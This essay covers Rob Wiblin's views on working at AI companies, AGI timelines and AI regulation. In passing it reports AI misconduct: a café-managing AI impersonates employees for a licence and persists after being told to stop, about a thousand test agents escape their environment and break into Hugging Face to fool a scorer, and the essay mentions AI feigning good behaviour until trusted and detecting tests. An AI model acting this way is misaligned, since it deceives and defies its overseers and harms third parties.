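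Wiblin put to Karnofsky the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. On that view, anyone who joins the race is part of the problem. Karnofsky thought this was wrong, because too many of the competitors don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, those competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

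Wiblin asked whether the other companies might slow down a little if they had one fewer rival. Karnofsky said AI progress would slow, mostly because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be contributing to it. If everyone who shares his fears refused to have anything to do with AI companies, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", and thought the world would be worse off overall.

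Karnofsky accepts that safety-minded staff speed up AI, so his case depends on them doing enough good to make up for it. His main example of how they could was from animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had asked companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The change was cheap enough that one company after another agreed, and he thought perhaps half or more had kept their word. An AI company that stays competitive could likewise develop safety measures so cheap that its rivals would adopt them. Wiblin asked why he would not put the effort into mandatory rules instead. Karnofsky agreed that the risk can't become really low without government policy, but said that companies are much easier to influence.

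One weakness of the comparison is that AI safety is harder to check than whether a barn contains cages. Karnofsky himself told Wiblin that the best strategy for an AI with bad goals might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. A company could then adopt every easy measure, see no bad behaviour and still be in danger. The measures can still be useful, but nobody can count their successes the way campaigners count cage-free pledges.

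Two resignations in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) described the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. Mowshowitz had told people never to take that kind of job. Coxon's announcement on X had 159 million views. Joe Benton's departure is harder for Karnofsky to explain, because Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Benton was moving to METR to examine the companies from outside.

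The following month Bengio published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. By contrast, Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that turning down such a job achieves nothing, since an equally talented engineer who doesn't care about extinction will take it. Somebody who does care can steer the research towards methods that might work on superintelligence, and can resign publicly if the company crosses a line. Halberstadt recommended announcing those lines before starting the job.

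Halberstadt's argument is persuasive for a single alignment job but weaker for a whole field. If many people refused at once, there would be fewer excellent replacements, and Karnofsky concedes that this would slow things down a bit. The argument also doesn't support taking a capabilities job, where a worried employee does much the same work as an unworried one.

Wiblin has also addressed the question himself. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours released his own episode, *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, which offered eight "strategic updates". That message is more forceful than the one he gave Mowshowitz, though asking people to reassess their work is different from telling them to resign.

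### Can a company's structure hold it back?

Karnofsky's case also depends on Anthropic continuing to put safety first when doing so becomes expensive. OpenAI had a structure designed to ensure this, with a nonprofit board that controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity instead of investors. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

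A year later, OpenAI was trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and Wiblin interviewed Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school. She explained that control of OpenAI was a valuable charitable asset, which the nonprofit couldn't give away. Members of the public can't sue to protect it, so that job falls mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Wiblin presented the contest as a few part-time directors against a company with enormous sums at stake.

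Wiblin brought Chan Loui back three times in the first half of 2025, as Elon Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, a judge ruled on Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The last episode's title was a question about whether OpenAI had given up or whether this was a new trap. Wiblin evidently doesn't take a company's account of its own governance on trust. He asked her who could enforce OpenAI's promises, much as he had told Joseph that governments would have to solve the problems that companies couldn't.

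### Is effective altruism too close to the industry?

Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from 80,000 Hours' main funder, then still called Open Philanthropy. He had led research there on how much AI matters, and he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. 80,000 Hours' website lists its Anthropic material under "Top-recommended organisations".

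Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) extended the criticism to the movement's grants, citing among its examples the fundraising body Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Alameda Research. All three mainly criticize the movement, its money and Anthropic, and their connection to Wiblin is through the circles he belongs to.

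The Trump administration has nearly the opposite complaint. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that it has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Olvera (2026) replied in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, even in AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone, and that the movement's giving has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. This answers the administration reasonably well, but it doesn't answer Williams, because giving to global health charities doesn't make anyone independent of Anthropic.

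Karnofsky replies more convincingly that if everyone who worries about AI avoids the companies, people who don't worry will run them. Wiblin can add that his show let Mowshowitz attack 80,000 Hours' own advice. But sincere people can still be biased. Bengio admitted in his open letter that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was safe.

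Wiblin also has indirect financial links to Anthropic. Tallinn, who has donated to 80,000 Hours, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, invested in it too. Listeners can't take these links into account unless they know about them, though the links aren't evidence that either man has influenced an episode. Newton tells readers at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The notes to Wiblin's interview with Karnofsky disclosed Karnofsky's stake in the company but not the donors' investments.

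## How soon does he expect AGI, and does he want it slowed down?

How urgently people should change careers depends partly on when AGI will arrive. In 2026, Wiblin published two essays on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI, or a step towards it, will arrive. Both essays focus on one step, fully automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do all the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This could start recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

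### His forecasts in January and July

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), recorded in January, Wiblin explained why people in AI had become less excited over the previous year. Companies had trained "reasoning" models on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, and hoped the skill would carry over to everything else. It mostly hadn't, and a model that was much better at logic still couldn't book a flight. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI R&D in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, given some surprising breakthroughs, and it began to feel plausible to him by 2029 or 2030.

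He now says this may be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Over the winter, programmers discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish long jobs by itself, and the mood reversed. In July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin brought his forecast for each step forward by about a year. He would be shocked by fully automated AI R&D in 2026, could imagine it in 2027, and found it plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

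The direction of the change is clear, but the forecast is hard to score because "imaginable" and "plausible" are not probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 was about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Wiblin's "plausible" could mean the same, or 15%.

### The evidence he used

METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures their time horizon, meaning the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human professional. The time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. By July the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure them properly.

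Wiblin gave four reasons for caution:

- The tasks are mostly well-specified programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies have worked harder on this skill than on any other.
- Programming is only part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over.
- The people METR times have never seen the software before. Somebody who works on it every day might need only a tenth as long.
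- A model that succeeds half the time can't replace anybody. METR's rule of thumb is that models always succeed on a third of such tasks, sometimes succeed on another third and never succeed on the rest, so extra attempts help only with the middle third.

Allowing for experienced staff would delay the milestone by only about a year, because at one doubling every four months, models make up a factor of ten in about 13 months. The kind of task is a more serious problem, because no number of doublings in programming can show that AI can do the rest of a researcher's job.

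Wiblin therefore paid close attention to messy work, where goals are vague and results take months to appear. The company Andon Labs had put AI models in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy to get electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook eggs, and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three.

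Wiblin described progress on messy tasks as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He said he would change his mind substantially if the AI-run shops began to compete with human managers. The shops are a more realistic test than a benchmark, but the test is small, and the results would be much easier to interpret if a human manager had been given the same premises and budget. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, and much of the San Francisco money went on rent. No one yet knows whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at clean work, which Wiblin considers one of the most important open questions in forecasting.

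He also took back part of his January argument. Models answer hard questions better if they first write out a long chain of reasoning, but this uses computing power for every question. In January he had attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking. He said some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer, so companies couldn't afford another tenfold increase and progress might slow. He began to correct this in February, in an update to the version on the 80,000 Hours Substack, after the research group Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

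By July the safety group Redwood Research had compared AI costs with human costs on METR's tasks. Models were thinking hundreds or thousands of times longer than several years earlier, mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a human longer. The cost of completing a task had stayed at about 3% of the human cost, so a company could let a model think 30 times as long and still pay no more than it would pay a person. Wiblin had mistaken the higher cost of bigger tasks for a rise in the price of the same work. He cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years.

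### What he doesn't know

Wiblin thinks four questions explain most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

1. How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without help? Excellent programming isn't enough. AI might have to match the most brilliant researchers, or huge numbers of fast but ordinary ones might do.
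2. Are current models missing something essential that is hard to train, such as original insight or the ability to learn from a few examples?
3. Does training on tasks with checkable answers also make AI better at tasks without them?
4. Would automating research speed it up much? If companies are short of chips to run experiments, replacing all of Anthropic's staff might only double the pace. It might also multiply it by ten or twenty.

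He adds that the AI industry has grown partly by taking chips that would have gone into phones and games. By about 2030 it will be using so many chips that it can't keep growing this way, and progress may slow if AI isn't improving itself by then.

There is now some evidence on the fourth question. In July, Wiblin was cautious about Anthropic's reports of how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code and suggested a better research direction than the staff 64% of the time. But the 64% figure came from cases Anthropic had picked because the humans had gone wrong. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, Claude did better only 20% of the time. METR has since spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, it found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. That doubling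 is about the low end of Wiblin's range, and Anthropic hasn't replaced its staff yet. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has also warned investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Wiblin's doubts about AI's progress in mathematics went out of date even faster. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points. Wiblin couldn't tell how impressed to be, because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing power it had used on open problems to get one success. He was a little surprised that AI hadn't done more in a subject that suits it so well, and said the renaissance he had once predicted hadn't happened, "at least not yet".

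It happened that autumn, with the many results that helped change Christiano's mind. In November Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and other proofs kept coming.

Wiblin was wrong about the pace, but this weakens his AGI forecast less than one might expect, because he had already decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at maths and to watch the cafés instead. He said he would change his mind if models began to have flashes of insight, since nobody trains them directly to do that. Christiano draws a broader lesson than Wiblin did in July, and expects AI to automate AI research much as it has automated maths.

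### How he came to favour slowing down

Wiblin could have signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but on balance he decided not to. In July 2026 he said he had been "pretty ambivalent" about slowing AI. By then he thought the world was approaching the point where the benefits of slowing would start to outweigh the downsides. Many people inside AI companies were frightened and wanted extra months or years to understand what they were building, and he thought they should have that time.

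Nearly 1,400 technology company employees asked the US government that month to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Their request makes it harder to dismiss Wiblin's position as an outsider's, though it also means he moved at about the same time as much of the industry.

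He recorded the essay on July 3. Later that month, about a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this mostly to learn how to fool the program scoring the test.

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

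### Why he doesn't rely on promises

Wiblin had already argued in April that voluntary promises deserve little trust, citing internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters. In them, the company estimated that about 10% of its revenue, or $16 billion a year, came from ads for scams and banned goods. One of its teams found a way to halve the scams coming from China. After Mark Zuckerberg heard about this, Meta disbanded the team, and the scams soon returned to nearly their old level. Meta disputes this account and says Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

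The company expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from high-risk scam advertisements in the United States alone. Wiblin concluded that penalties must grow with the profit from an offence and with the chance of getting away with it. If a practice earns $7 billion and regulators catch it half the time, the fine must exceed $14 billion to make the practice unprofitable on average. He also wanted regulators to monitor AI companies from the inside, as the Federal Reserve does by placing supervisors in large banks. AI companies are probably harder to oversee than an advertising business, since AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

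In another essay released the same day, Wiblin defended Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or from letting AI alone decide to kill people. When the company refused to drop these terms, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label previously used only for foreign adversaries. Critics said that people who had spent years asking for government control of AI were now complaining about getting it.

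Wiblin replied that what a government does with its power matters as much as whether it has any, so someone can want it to have a power and still object when officials abuse it. He accepted that the Pentagon might reasonably have ended the contract and found another supplier. But he thought no democracy requires a company to sell its product for any purpose the government chooses, or face destruction. The dispute also shows a difficulty with his own programme, because officials who gain the power to restrain AI companies can use it to punish them. His later proposals include a way for companies to overturn plainly political decisions quickly in court.

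### His plan for Congress

In a video essay that 80,000 Hours released in November, after the midterms, Wiblin said he thought the newly elected Congress could soon pass measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their models from theft, restoring controls on chip exports to China and protecting whistleblowers. He thought it could also question company staff under oath and use funding bills to expand CAISI, the government's main AI agency, which has about $15 million a year. Britain spends something like 50 times as much, relative to the size of its economy.

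He expected that tougher rules would require another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face incident, and he wanted good proposals ready when it came. Two of those proposals would directly slow recursive self-improvement.

One proposal would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, leaving less for training new models and running experiments. Suppose a company now uses 40% for customers and 60% for research. An 80% minimum would cut the research share to 20%, a third of what it was. A regulator could raise or lower the minimum as the danger changed, but would have to keep raising it to limit research computing. Wiblin's July essay put growth in the world's available computing power at threefold a year, and a company growing at that pace would regain its original amount of research computing within a year.

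The other rule would let companies use a model internally only if it had finished training at least six months earlier. If each generation of AI could build the next in three months, a company would get through six generations in 18 months without the rule, but only two with it, because each cycle would take nine months. However fast AI researchers became, a company could never get through more than two generations a year. The drawback is that safety researchers inside the company would also have to wait for the best models.

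Wiblin also wants to ban models that can do too much without writing down their reasoning, and to place government auditors in AI companies. He says halting data centre construction would be useful but insufficient, because companies could still move the chips they already have from serving customers to research.

### Could it work?

At first glance, enforcement looks fairly easy. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Wiblin says that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. He says these machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

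But his two main rules depend on what happens inside those buildings. A company could count a friendly research firm as a customer, or keep adjusting a model after declaring its training finished. Two rivals could use each other's newest public models during the six-month wait for their own. Auditors could catch much of this if they had full access and the rules defined these terms precisely, so Wiblin's proposals for inspection have to come first. Tools like the ones Milton is building would help.

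China is a harder problem. In a recent video for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez puts China's best models only six months behind America's. If China didn't slow down too, a six-month delay in every American research cycle could quickly use up that lead. Wiblin suggests showing Chinese officials the evidence that had alarmed Washington, offering concessions such as looser chip controls, threatening to race and win, and, as a last resort, sabotaging Chinese projects. These measures work badly together. American officials would find it hard to threaten to win the race after explaining that winning could be fatal, and Congress would have to restore chip controls before diplomats could offer to loosen them.

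Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, was more modest when Reed interviewed him. He thought China's policy would change mostly because China itself saw the dangers, and next because it saw America regulating its own companies. That favours starting with domestic rules, as Wiblin does, and building any agreement in small steps.

For now Wiblin doesn't have the votes in Congress, where overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September, citing China, and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards the lighter rules that his libertarian think tank, Cato, prefers (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).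 Ball told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", and Wiblin's plan to wait for a shock partly accepts this. The plan's weakness is that the Hugging Face incident was already a shock, and in September it led to pledges and an accord but no federal law.

Still, legislators are considering ideas close to his. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's failed safety bill SB 1047, is about to enter the House and wants "very strong action", according to *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026).

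In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that "We're going to slow you down" was not a winning political position. Klein preferred requiring companies to meet a condition before releasing a product. A minimum share for customers is easier to defend politically than a pause, because it lets people keep using the AI they have.

Wiblin proposes public pressure as a way to win the missing votes. On November 25 he published seven projects for people who can't change jobs, beginning with telling friends and family candidly about their worries, speaking up on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting their elected representatives. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet care enough to make politicians act. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll on the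 midterms that fits this description. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

Wiblin also believes that somebody is paying for networks of fake accounts to make opposition to regulation look popular, and he wants real people to answer them. A politician reading replies may not be able to tell real people from fake accounts, so visiting a representative's office is probably a better use of time than posting online.
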